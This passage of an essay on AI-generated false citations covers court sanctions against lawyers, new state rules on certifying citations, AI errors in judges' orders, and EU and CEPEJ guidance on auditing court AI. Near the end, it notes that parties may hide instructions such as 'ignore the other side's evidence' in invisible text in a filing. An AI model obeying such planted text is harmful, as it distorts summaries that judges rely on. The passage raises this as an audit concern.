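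MacMull first emailed Feldman privately, listing the errors and asking him to withdraw the brief. Feldman blamed his loss of access to a research service, asked MacMull to check a new draft, and falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull wrote to the judge four days after his first email.

Failla then issued an order to show cause, which requires a person to explain why the court should not punish them. Rule 11 requires a judge who acts without a request from the other side to issue such an order, describe the conduct and allow time for a reply. In reply, Feldman compared lawyers to the scribes of the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and attributed a quotation to *Mata* that does not appear there. Failla reports that a Google search traced the words to a law firm's article about the case.

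While waiting for the hearing, Feldman filed a proposed reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" at 908 F.3d 49 and 44 F. Supp. 3d 1. The first citation points to a page in a criminal appeal, *United States v. Camara*, and the second to a case about regulating pet sales. Feldman had meant a New York decision, *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

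At the hearing in August 2025, Failla put Feldman under oath and asked how he had prepared his filings. He said he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features. He had then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, using vLex, Paxton AI (a citation checker) and a final AI check. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. Failla said that a quarter of his cases did not exist, and Feldman corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

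Feldman suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla didn't believe him and concluded that AI had generated the citations from the start. Either way, three rounds of software review left 14 fabricated cases in the brief. If software can rewrite citations as well as flag them, someone has to check the text again after the last round. In the *Concord* case, Claude changed the title and authors of a correct reference while formatting it.

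In February 2026, Failla struck Affable's motion and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. Because this sanction ends a case, she had to weigh five factors: whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much he harmed others, whether there was a pattern, whether he corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them. She gave the pattern particular weight because Feldman had filed false citations three times, twice after a warning. She did not accept his excuse that he had been short of time. In her view, a lawyer who can't verify a citation should leave it out.

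In October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull's side $38,877.59. According to The National Law Review (2026), MacMull had asked for $43,086.59 at $575 an hour, and Failla cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practises alone and has limited means. The $4,209 cut implies original fees of $42,090, or about 73 hours at that rate, some of them spent on the fee request itself. *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Failla thought Feldman had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they first tried to collect.

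Feldman had argued that MacMull's investigation was unnecessary. Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report false citations in other people's filings. Awards like this one give opponents more reason to check citations, but only if the person at fault can pay.

### When a false citation is bad faith

The standard of fault depends on who raises the problem and which court hears it. An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions has to serve a motion on the signer and wait 21 days before filing it, so that the signer can withdraw or correct the paper. A judge who acts without a motion doesn't have to allow that period, and appeals courts require more serious fault in those cases. Judges also have an inherent power, independent of Rule 11, to punish people who abuse the court's process.

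| Basis for the sanction | Second Circuit (includes New York) | Eleventh Circuit (includes Alabama) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's motion under Rule 11 | The inquiry was unreasonable | The inquiry was unreasonable |
| Judge's own order under Rule 11 | Subjective bad faith | Conduct "akin to contempt" |
| Inherent power | Subjective bad faith | Subjective bad faith, or conduct that amounts to it |

Subjective bad faith concerns what the person actually knew or believed, but courts also treat conscious avoidance as bad faith. A person consciously avoids a fact if they know it is very likely true and choose not to find out. Someone who files a chatbot's false citation without knowing it is false can therefore still be in bad faith. Failla concluded that Feldman either knew his method would produce false citations or was aware of a high probability that it would.

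The more AI-generated citations a brief contains, the more likely it is that at least one is false. At the error rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, that chance is about 98% for a brief with sixty such citations. A lawyer who knows that models make these errors can't reasonably expect all sixty to be right, even though it is reasonable to trust most of them.

A judge can find bad faith even when a lawyer shows remorse. In August 2026, a federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer $3,500 over two error-filled motions in a trademark dispute between taco restaurants, according to Steele (2026), in *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors In Taco TM Beef*. The judge found subjective bad faith although the lawyer had apologised and promised to change how he verified his work.

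A judge can also find a violation of Rule 11 and impose no sanction. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case in Brooklyn in which a lawyer cited a non-existent decision, "A.M. v. City of New York". He admitted that he had used AI to find cases and had not checked them. A magistrate judge warned him that further errors would bring sanctions but did not order him to show cause. In October 2026, Judge Margo Brodie held that he had violated Rule 11 but imposed nothing beyond the warning, because the rule lets judges decide whether to punish a violation.

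Courts tend to punish the errors that are easiest to prove. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations in two briefs. Under his definition, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a citation was fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not at the cited location and had nothing to do with the lawyer's point. He excluded wrong page numbers, wrong names, and even cases whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, though he called those grossly misleading. The duty to read covers all of these errors, but bad faith is harder to establish for a misstated holding because a lawyer can often defend it as an aggressive interpretation.

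Gorenstein had also ordered the lawyer to describe in detail how she drafted the briefs. She described her "typical" process, in which she checks every citation by hand. He concluded that she could not have done this for these briefs, because a manual check would have exposed the false citations at once.

### A law firm's own responsibility

Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners and employees unless there are exceptional circumstances. *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a business dispute in Alabama, tested whether a firm can avoid this responsibility by showing that it did not know about the violation.

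In May 2025, Joshua Watkins, a partner at Burrill Watkins, filed a brief that attributed one case to a federal court in Utah that had never decided it. The brief's citation for another case led to a child custody decision. He later emailed the judge a corrected version that still had the Utah error. He blamed a filing mistake, then the court's staff and the opposing lawyers, and misled his own clients about what had happened.

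In *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation* (2026), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected the firm's argument that Watkins had hidden the problem from it. She reasoned that excusing ignorance would give partners an incentive not to know what their colleagues were doing. The firm had paid for ChatGPT since early 2024 and encouraged its lawyers to use it, but she found no evidence that the firm had any meaningful controls. She contrasted the firm with one she had not disqualified in an earlier case, *Johnson v. Dunn*.

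Manasco suspended Watkins from practice in her district for three months and removed him and the firm from the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) quotes her orders that the firm pay $11,453 to one group of defendants and that the firm and Watkins together pay $35,603.90 to another. She also made them send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases.

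Buying an AI tool and instructing it to be careful is a weak control. A forensic analyst hired by the firm found a standing instruction in Watkins's ChatGPT account to check case law against Justia, a free legal website, before using it, but it is unclear whether Watkins added this before or after the false citations. A firm would do better to have a second person open every cited authority and to keep a record of who did it. Manasco criticised the firm for not explaining how it enforced any policy, so a written policy alone may not protect a firm. In *Ayinde*, the English court similarly said that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical measures to prevent such errors.

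The two American judges treated the clients differently. Manasco regarded the Riveras as victims and did not sanction them. Failla entered judgment against Affable, although nothing in her opinion suggests the client knew of the false citations. She relied on a Supreme Court rule that clients are bound by what their lawyers do. The rule prevents a party from escaping a loss by blaming its lawyer, but here it put the heaviest penalty on a client that could hardly have checked the brief.

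### Disclosure or certification

Some courts have added rules for AI. Disclosure rules require filers to say they used it, and certification rules require them to state that they checked the result.

Several of Florida's judicial circuits, the regional divisions of its trial courts, required both disclosure and certification. The Seventh Judicial Circuit's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* (2026) required lawyers and self-represented people to disclose the use of generative AI on the face of a filing and certify that they had personally reviewed it and verified its accuracy. The Florida Bar's *11th and 17th circuits order disclosure, certification of AI use in court filings* describes similar orders in Miami-Dade and Broward counties, whose penalties included contempt and disciplinary referral.

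Florida's Supreme Court replaced these orders with one statewide rule, which took effect on 15 June 2026. The court amended Rule 2.515 in case No. SC2026-0673, part of the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) orders of 28 May. Under the amended rule, everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", but does not have to disclose any use of AI. A companion order, AOSC26-12, forbids lower courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Admin Order 26-24* (2026) withdrew that circuit's rule four days later.

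New York also has a new rule, Part 161. Under the rule, lawyers and parties who use AI must understand its capabilities and limits and make sure that their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authorities (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*).

| Rule | When it applies | What the signer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Every filing | Make a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts |
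| Florida circuit orders, before June 2026 | Filings prepared with generative AI | Disclose the AI and certify a personal check |
| Florida Rule 2.515, as amended | Every filing | Represent that the authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| New York Part 161 | Filings prepared with AI | Understand the tool and ensure accuracy |

Disclosure could help a busy judge decide which filings to check first. But it depends on the filer's honesty, and people who hide their errors will probably also hide their use of AI. Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI spreads into ordinary research services, because if most lawyers disclose using it, disclosure no longer helps judges identify the risky filings. Certification without disclosure avoids having to define AI and also covers human errors.

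Critics can fairly say that such rules add little. As The National Law Review points out, lawyers had to verify their authorities long before AI existed. The Florida court says the new sanctions clause isn't meant to change its existing powers. Feldman's signature already certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11, so a more specific promise might not have changed his behaviour.

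Defenders reply that an explicit rule makes clear what to check and covers people without professional training. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) describes the amendment as extending the certification to unrepresented parties. Federal courts would gain less from such a rule, because Rule 11 already covers unrepresented parties. A specific certification also makes it harder for signers to claim ignorance later, because they have stated that the cases exist.

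The Florida amendment may go further than the old duty. The signer vouches for the grounds of the document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the statement about citations has no such qualification. If that statement is read literally, one wrong digit in a citation makes it false, however careful the signer was. Judges presumably won't punish typing errors, since the rule allows sanctions but doesn't require them.

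The word "accurately" could mean only that the name and reference are right, or also that the authority supports the proposition it is cited for. On the first reading, the lawyer who cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule it does not address would have complied.

### People without lawyers

Self-represented people account for more than half of the American decisions in Charlotin's database. They are the least able to check citations, because free databases have gaps and commercial ones are expensive. Some law libraries have public Westlaw or Lexis terminals. Feldman knew of one at a bar association library, but a person with a job and a filing deadline may not be able to get there.

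Litigants without lawyers have the same duty under Rule 11, but its "reasonable under the circumstances" standard lets a judge consider their position. The official notes to the rule, which Manasco quotes, list a person's legal training and financial resources among the factors that may affect a sanction. Conscious avoidance is also harder to show against someone who has never heard that chatbots invent cases. A warning from the court removes that defence, which is one reason to warn litigants early. Florida's companion order lets courts keep educating the public about AI and warning people about sanctions.

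Some penalties hardly affect people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose, but others are more severe for them. Florida's rule allows a judge to dismiss the case, which may be far worse than a fine for a tenant facing eviction or a parent in a custody dispute.

Failla's advice to leave out what one can't verify is practical for self-represented people because American courts generally read their filings generously, so a clear account of the facts may do more good than a list of cases they have never opened. They could use AI to find candidate cases, open each one in a free database, and cite only those that contain the point. But the best authority may be one they can't get. Free access to opinions would help with this problem, which a rule that only tells people to verify doesn't address.

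### Whether sanctions deter

False citations keep appearing despite sanctions. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating", and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 cases on federal dockets in the first three months of that year. Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

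This argument isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how many false citations there would have been without sanctions. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 100,000 in the next, and the share with false citations falls from 2% to 1%. The number of filings with false citations rises from 200 to 1,000, even though each filing is half as likely to contain one. Better detection would make the recorded increase even larger. The rise therefore shows that sanctions have not solved the problem, but they may still have some effect.

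Repeat offenders are stronger evidence, at least about themselves. In the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York, a judge imposed a financial penalty and restricted further filings in September 2025. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that the plaintiff then filed a flurry of motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, and that even its response to a request for more sanctions contained hallucinated cases. Clough (2026), in *Atty's 'Fabricated Quotes,' 'Reliance on AI' Panned By Judge*, describes a lawyer, in a suit against Roc Nation, whom several courts had already sanctioned or warned. But lawyers who changed their habits after one fine, or after reading about someone else's, don't appear in the records.

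Checking a brief can also cost more than the usual fine. Manasco lists several cases in which lawyers promptly accepted responsibility and paid between $500 and $3,000. At five minutes each, opening and checking sixty authorities takes five hours, worth $2,875 at MacMull's rate. A lawyer on a fixed fee who thought only about money might skip the work, since the fine comes only if someone notices an error. The risks of reputational damage, professional discipline, and fee awards as large as those in *Flycatcher* and *Rivera* change this calculation.

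Courts have reserved their heaviest penalties for people who lied or repeated the error after a warning. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit a mistake quickly than to check the citations before filing.

In early 2026, some Florida circuits had disclosure and certification orders and others did not, so a researcher could test whether these orders reduce false citations. The researcher could randomly sample filings from both groups, look up every citation, and compare how the rates of false ones changed after each order. Sampling filings would avoid relying on the errors that judges happened to notice.

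## Independent checks on high-risk use by courts

Judges and their staff use AI too, and a false source can do more harm in a court order than in a brief because people have to obey the order. Rule 11 does not cover court orders, since it applies only to papers that parties present to a court. But judges have an ethical duty to work competently and diligently. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham Law School, has pointed out that judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of error as lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

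### Errors in three court orders

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey allowed investors to continue a class action against CorMedix, a company they accuse of lying about one of its drugs. Three weeks later, CorMedix's lawyer wrote to the judge about errors in his opinion. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed three kinds of error: statements attributed to the defendants that they say they never made, quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited for them, and misreported outcomes of cited cases.

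A database lookup would not have caught these errors, because the cited decisions were real. A text search could have exposed the false quotations. To find the other errors, someone would have had to read the decisions and compare the statements attributed to the defendants with the case record.

In a letter to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of both the law school and Neals's chambers (a judge's office and staff). Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results his clerks verify. This one skipped that review because an early draft was mistakenly entered on the docket, the court's official record of the case. Neals withdrew the opinion. In late August he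 issued a corrected one and again declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal district court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that paused a state law banning diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, News From The States reported. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order misquoted state law and mentioned people who were not parties to the case. The defendants asked Wingate to correct the order, and he replaced it three days after issuing it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a drafting assistant. An early draft had reached the docket without the usual review.

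Both judges' letters confirm that their staff skipped the entire review, including the citation check. Neither judge explains who filed the draft or whether he himself had read it. The letters are weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, because they share several nearly identical sentences. For example, both call the text "a draft that should have never been docketed".

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court refused to reopen a divorce case in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The false cases probably came from a lawyer. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after serving her by publication, which means giving public notice to someone the other side cannot find. Shahid had moved to Texas, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

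On appeal in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia appeal judge Watkins (not the lawyer in *Rivera*) noted that the order appeared to have been written by Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch. American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign, and Lynch had already cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Of the 15 citations in her appeal brief, 11 were fictitious or irrelevant, and she cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees. The court fined Lynch the maximum of $2,500 and ordered a new hearing.

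Georgia's Court of Appeals corrects legal errors and does not hear new evidence, so Watkins made no finding on how the cases got into the order or which check the trial court had skipped. Looking up the two citations before the trial judge signed the order would presumably have revealed the problem in minutes.

Shahid's appeal was also easier to win because the cases did not exist. When a hearing has no transcript, as here, an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The court held that Shahid had overcome this presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself. If the order had misrepresented two real cases, she would have had to argue about what they meant, and the presumption might have been harder to overcome.

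Eleven days after the decision, Schwall (2025) issued *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, which set rules for proposed orders as well as briefs in his division of a Georgia trial court. Emadi (2026), a judge in the same court, issued an order with the same title a year later. Certification makes the lawyer responsible for checking the citations, but the lawyer has an interest in the result. The check is more independent if a court employee opens the cited cases before the judge signs the order.

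### New checks in the judges' chambers

Judge Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review process. The written ban may prevent misunderstandings, but the intern had already broken an unwritten ban and a strict law school policy. Neals also distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools with built-in AI, and he considers those tools unavoidable. They can make errors too, so his chambers will need the review even if everyone obeys the ban.

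Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This is a simple and effective defence against fabricated citations, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. It is less effective against misrepresented authorities, because those cases do exist, but it gives the judge the opinion along with the draft.

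Wingate's rule provides independent verification, in which someone who did not produce the work checks it against the original sources. Federal guidance is less strict. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the interim guidance it had sent to all federal courts that July. The guidance recommends that people who use AI "independently verify" its output and warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI. A clerk who checks her own AI-assisted draft is independent of the software, but she may repeat a misreading she made while writing.

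Nobody knows how often courts make such errors. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does not systematically track even the cases in which judges have acted against parties over AI use in their filings. Neals and Wingate removed their faulty orders from public view so that no one, including people without lawyers, would rely on them, but this makes errors by judges harder to study. A prominent "withdrawn" label on the public copies would have reduced the risk of reliance and let outsiders examine the mistakes.

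### Which uses are high-risk

Courts can't check every AI-assisted email as carefully as an opinion, so they need to decide which uses matter most. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) defines four levels of risk. The consortium is a joint project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells Westlaw and its AI tools.

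Minimal-risk uses, such as summarising a meeting, are unlikely to affect anyone's rights, and a person can easily spot mistakes. In moderate-risk uses, the AI informs professional work but does not interpret the law independently. These uses include legal research on a reliable platform, where a person has to verify the citations and case descriptions. A use is high-risk if the AI interprets or applies the law in a way that could directly affect a person's rights, due process or the outcome of a case. Examples include drafting a judicial opinion and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

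At the highest level, unacceptable risk, courts should not let AI make the decision even under human supervision. This level covers automated decisions about incarceration, family relations or housing, and assessments of whether a witness is telling the truth.

In February 2025, the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) rated drafting an opinion as moderate risk. By August, the consortium had moved this use to high risk because opinions affect precedent and individual rights. Both versions require a person to check the citations in an AI-drafted opinion, so the drafts in Neals's and Wingate's chambers would have failed either standard. The high-risk level also requires that person to apply legal judgment, which may include substantially revising the draft.

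The August text also treats a use as unacceptable if even an AI first draft could improperly influence the final decision, perhaps without the judge noticing. That could apply to many AI-drafted opinions. A judge could reduce this risk by deciding the case and writing down the main reasons before asking for a draft.

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk AI systems, and point 8 covers the administration of justice. *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), summarizes these as systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts.

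| Use by a court | Consortium, February 2025 | Consortium, August 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a staff meeting | Minimal | Minimal | Not high-risk |
| Legal research on a reliable platform | Moderate | Moderate | High-risk if the provider intends the system for judges' research |
| Drafting an opinion | Moderate | High | High-risk if the provider intends the system to help judges apply the law |
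| Predicting reoffending | High | High | Banned in some forms, otherwise probably high-risk |

The EU is stricter about research. This seems justified for judges, since the errors in the CorMedix opinion arose from an intern's research. An opponent and a judge can catch a lawyer's research mistake, but a judge's mistake may go straight into a binding decision.

The EU definition has a gap because it depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The consortium looks instead at how a person actually uses it. An intern who researches an opinion with a general chatbot is clearly making a high-risk use of AI, but if the chatbot's maker never intended it for judges, the Act's duties for high-risk systems may not apply to the maker.

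A citation checker that a court runs on a finished draft may also fall outside the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed. An exemption would make simple checkers easier for courts to adopt, but courts would have to test them without relying on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

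Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) and override the output. A court that uses such a system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

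The person overseeing a high-risk AI system under Article 14 of the EU AI Act may be the same judge or clerk who asked it for help, so the article doesn't guarantee independent verification. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent rule for a judge who relies on an AI system's account of the law.

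These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready (Council of the European Union, 2026). Until then, courts in the EU have to rely mainly on their own rules and on older law, such as data protection and the right to a fair trial.

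Even after 2027, no outside body will have to assess an AI system before courts use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess their own compliance, without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to assess it). The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended Article 43 but apparently kept this arrangement. Its Recital 43 mentions biometric systems as the only Annex III systems for which notified bodies currently need designation codes.

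Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the self-assessment procedure. The provider examines its own quality management, technical documentation and development process. A court service that builds an AI system and puts it into use under its own name becomes the provider and assesses itself.

Self-assessment makes the provider write down how the system works, which helps anyone who later investigates a failure. It also avoids delays if there are too few qualified assessors. But a provider has a financial reason to interpret doubtful test results generously, and a court that built its own system may not want to admit that it wasted public money.

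The Commission can change the arrangement without a new law, because Article 43 lets it require outside assessment for some or all of the systems in points 2 to 8. It has to consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. Courts that record errors in AI-assisted drafts would give the Commission evidence for that decision. Without such records, self-assessment could seem to work well because nobody had looked for failures.

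### What CEPEJ recommends

CEPEJ's non-binding guidelines, adopted in December 2025, are meant for courts throughout the Council of Europe, which has many members outside the EU. Unlike the AI Act, they give specific advice on false citations. CEPEJ recommends that court systems validate legal citations automatically, draw only on certified official sources, and alert the user to any content they cannot verify against an authoritative database.

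These measures would work best in a country with a complete official database. Elsewhere, many alerts would flag real authorities missing from the database, as with the roughly 10% of citations in American appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues could not find in CourtListener. Automatic validation would also miss most of the errors in the CorMedix opinion unless it checked quotations and holdings as well as references.

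The restriction to official sources also has a drawback, because a judge would still need a citator, which in the United States is usually a commercial product.

CEPEJ recommends rigorous evaluation of AI systems before use and independent technical audits. It also wants courts to keep control of their data and have the right to verify a system's algorithms and training data. A court could write these rights into its contract before buying a system, when the vendor has the strongest reason to agree.

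CEPEJ proposes introducing AI in stages. Courts would begin with administrative tasks, then run pilots on simple matters such as small claims with all the evidence on paper. The last stage includes draft decisions for highly standardised cases, with a judge analysing and approving each one. Courts would reach this stage only after good results in the earlier ones, and would need a plan for returning to the old method.

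According to CEPEJ, matters that affect fundamental rights, involve children or people without legal capacity, or could deprive someone of liberty "require full human judicial intervention", with AI limited to technical support. A judge could presumably use AI to transcribe a hearing in a custody dispute but not to draft the reasons for removing a child. CEPEJ doesn't say clearly whether legal research counts as technical support.

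The recommendation that courts use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making is hard to accept as written. Current language models can explain an answer, but the explanation may not reflect how they reached it, so the rule could exclude every model that courts now use. CEPEJ also makes a more practical demand, that the system identify a specific source for each statement. A reader can then check the statement without knowing how the model produced it.

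CEPEJ says that systems used in decisions about liberty should promote alternatives to imprisonment. Many people would support that aim, but a system that favours one kind of sentence could influence judges improperly. CEPEJ also warns against designing AI to be persuasive for that reason.

Current practice falls short of these recommendations. In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed 43 member states. Of the 33 that replied, 46% confirmed that their courts use generative AI. Of these, 74% mentioned standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52% customised ones. CEPEJ prefers customised systems connected to official legal databases, partly because courts can control them more easily.

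### Auditing a tool and checking an opinion

Courts need to know both how often an AI system makes mistakes and whether a particular opinion contains any. Auditors learn the first by testing the system, and reviewers learn the second by checking the opinion, so neither check can replace the other.

Suppose an auditor finds that 1% of a legal research system's citations are false. If the errors are independent, an opinion with 30 of the system's citations has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of containing at least one false one. So even if the system deserves its good audit result, someone still has to check the cited cases before the judge signs the opinion.

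An opinion with no citation errors is equally weak evidence about the system. If all 30 citations in an opinion are correct, the system's true error rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). An auditor would have to check about 300 independent citations and find no errors to conclude, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

An audit also becomes outdated when the provider changes the model, the search index or the instructions. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts therefore recommends ongoing testing, with answers vetted by several lawyers who know the subject and the jurisdiction. It advises changing the questions over time so that vendors can't prepare their products for a known test. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented in advance do not.

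Auditors should include hostile documents in their tests. CEPEJ warns that parties may hide instructions to an AI system in a filing, for example in invisible text. A system could summarise ordinary briefs accurately and still distort a brief containing a hidden instruction to ignore the other side's evidence. A person who compared that summary with the brief's visible text might notice the distortion without knowing what caused it.

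An audit of approved systems would probably not have prevented the errors in *CorMedix* or *Shahid*. Neals's intern used a chatbot that chambers policy prohibited, and the order in *Shahid* apparently came from a lawyer. Someone checking the final text could have found the errors in both cases, whichever tool produced them. A court that has to choose where to start should therefore begin by checking the text it is about to issue.

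Audits are more useful for finding errors that no single document reveals. If a system tends to retrieve precedents that favour landlords, each opinion may cite real cases accurately while tenants lose more often than they should. A clerk who checks one opinion at a time would probably miss this bias, but an auditor can find it by running many similar disputes through the system and comparing the results.

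### Who could check a court's work

Several kinds of people could provide an independent check. The table describes their position mainly in American federal courts.

| Checker | What they can inspect | Independence | Cost | Main legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clerk or judge | Draft, sources and case file | Did not write the draft, but works in the same court | Staff time | The deciding judge remains responsible |
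| Law librarian | Citations, quotations and later history | Outside the judge's chambers, but usually a court employee | Staff time and database access | Should not advise on the outcome |
| Court-appointed expert | AI systems, data and technical evidence | Outside the court and not hired by either side | Fees, which the parties usually pay in civil cases | Parties may question the expert, who generally can't testify about domestic law |
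| Special master | Large or sensitive records, including logs | Outside the court and subject to rules on conflicts of interest | Fees, usually from the parties | Civil cases, on limited grounds |
| System auditor | Tests, logs, settings and documentation | Depends on who selects and pays the auditor | A contract for each system | Trade secrets and confidential court data |

A second clerk is the easiest choice because he can see everything and already has a duty of confidentiality. At five minutes per source, opening forty authorities would take him three hours and twenty minutes. But he works for the same judge, and may hesitate to challenge a colleague or a conclusion the judge clearly favours. Judges on an appeal panel can check one another's drafts, but a trial judge sits alone, and one with fewer than two clerks can't adopt Wingate's rule.

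A second reader helps more when the two readers miss different errors. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second reader misses half of the errors the first missed, perhaps because both trust the same citation software, both will miss 10%. The second reader should therefore work from the sources, not from the first reader's notes.

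A law librarian in another office would probably share fewer of the author's assumptions. Librarians know how to search for obscure cases and interpret gaps in databases, so they are well suited to checking whether a cited case exists, whether it is quoted accurately and how later decisions have treated it. They could also serve several judges, including those without clerks. The judge and clerks should still decide whether a case supports the court's conclusion, because that is a legal question.

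Experts and special masters suit narrower problems. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint an expert, who must report their findings to the parties and answer the parties' questions. The expert could examine a disputed face recognition system or the data behind a risk score. Under the code of conduct for federal judges, a judge can also get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert, but only after telling the parties and giving them a chance to object and respond. This process would be too slow for routine citation checks.

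A court can appoint a special master, often a retired judge or experienced lawyer, to handle part of a case. The federal civil rules permit this for matters before or after trial that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. For instance, a master could compare an AI-generated summary with thousands of confidential documents and report any omissions to the judge. The court must consider whether the expense is fair to the parties. The federal rule covers only civil cases, so courts cannot use it in criminal cases, where a person's liberty is at stake.

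System auditors cost more at the start, but a court can use one audit for thousands of cases. The main difficulty is keeping the auditors independent. A vendor that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and a court that has already bought a system may not want to hear about its faults. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts suggests oversight boards of judges, legal scholars, technologists and ethics experts. Such a board could choose the auditor and publish the results, so that neither the vendor nor the purchasing office would make those decisions.

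### Judicial independence and confidential drafts

Judges have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their drafts. In a securities case like *CorMedix*, someone who saw an early draft could use it to trade shares. A judge may also change her mind while writing, and might write less freely if outsiders could read every version. If a government ministry ran the checks, it could use the error reports to pressure judges who ruled against it.

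Supporters of outside checks can reply that the checker only reports discrepancies and doesn't decide anything. That argument is convincing when the discrepancy has a clear answer. A checker who reports that a case doesn't exist, or that a quotation doesn't appear in it, hasn't told the judge how to rule. Judge Neals, for example, corrected his opinion and reached the same result.

The reply is weaker when the checker has to interpret the law. A checker who tells a judge that a case does not support a proposition may be pointing out an obvious error or taking a side on a disputed point of law. How a case supports a ruling is often the question the judge has to decide. A checker could avoid much of this problem by sending the judge the relevant passage and marking the point as uncertain.

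Even accurate reports can be unfair if the checker chooses which judges to examine. A court could prevent this by requiring checks on every draft in a defined category, or on a random sample. The judiciary could also appoint the checkers for fixed terms, so that no minister or litigant could remove them over an unwelcome report.

To protect a draft's secrecy, the court could often send the checker only a list of its citations and quotations, without the reasoning or the parties' names. The list might still reveal which way the judge is leaning, especially if every case on it favours one side, so sensitive drafts should stay with court employees. A lawyer's proposed order needs much less protection because it shows what the lawyer wants rather than what the judge thinks. An outside checker could have examined the order in *Shahid* before the trial judge signed it, and would have learned nothing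 about the judge's deliberations.

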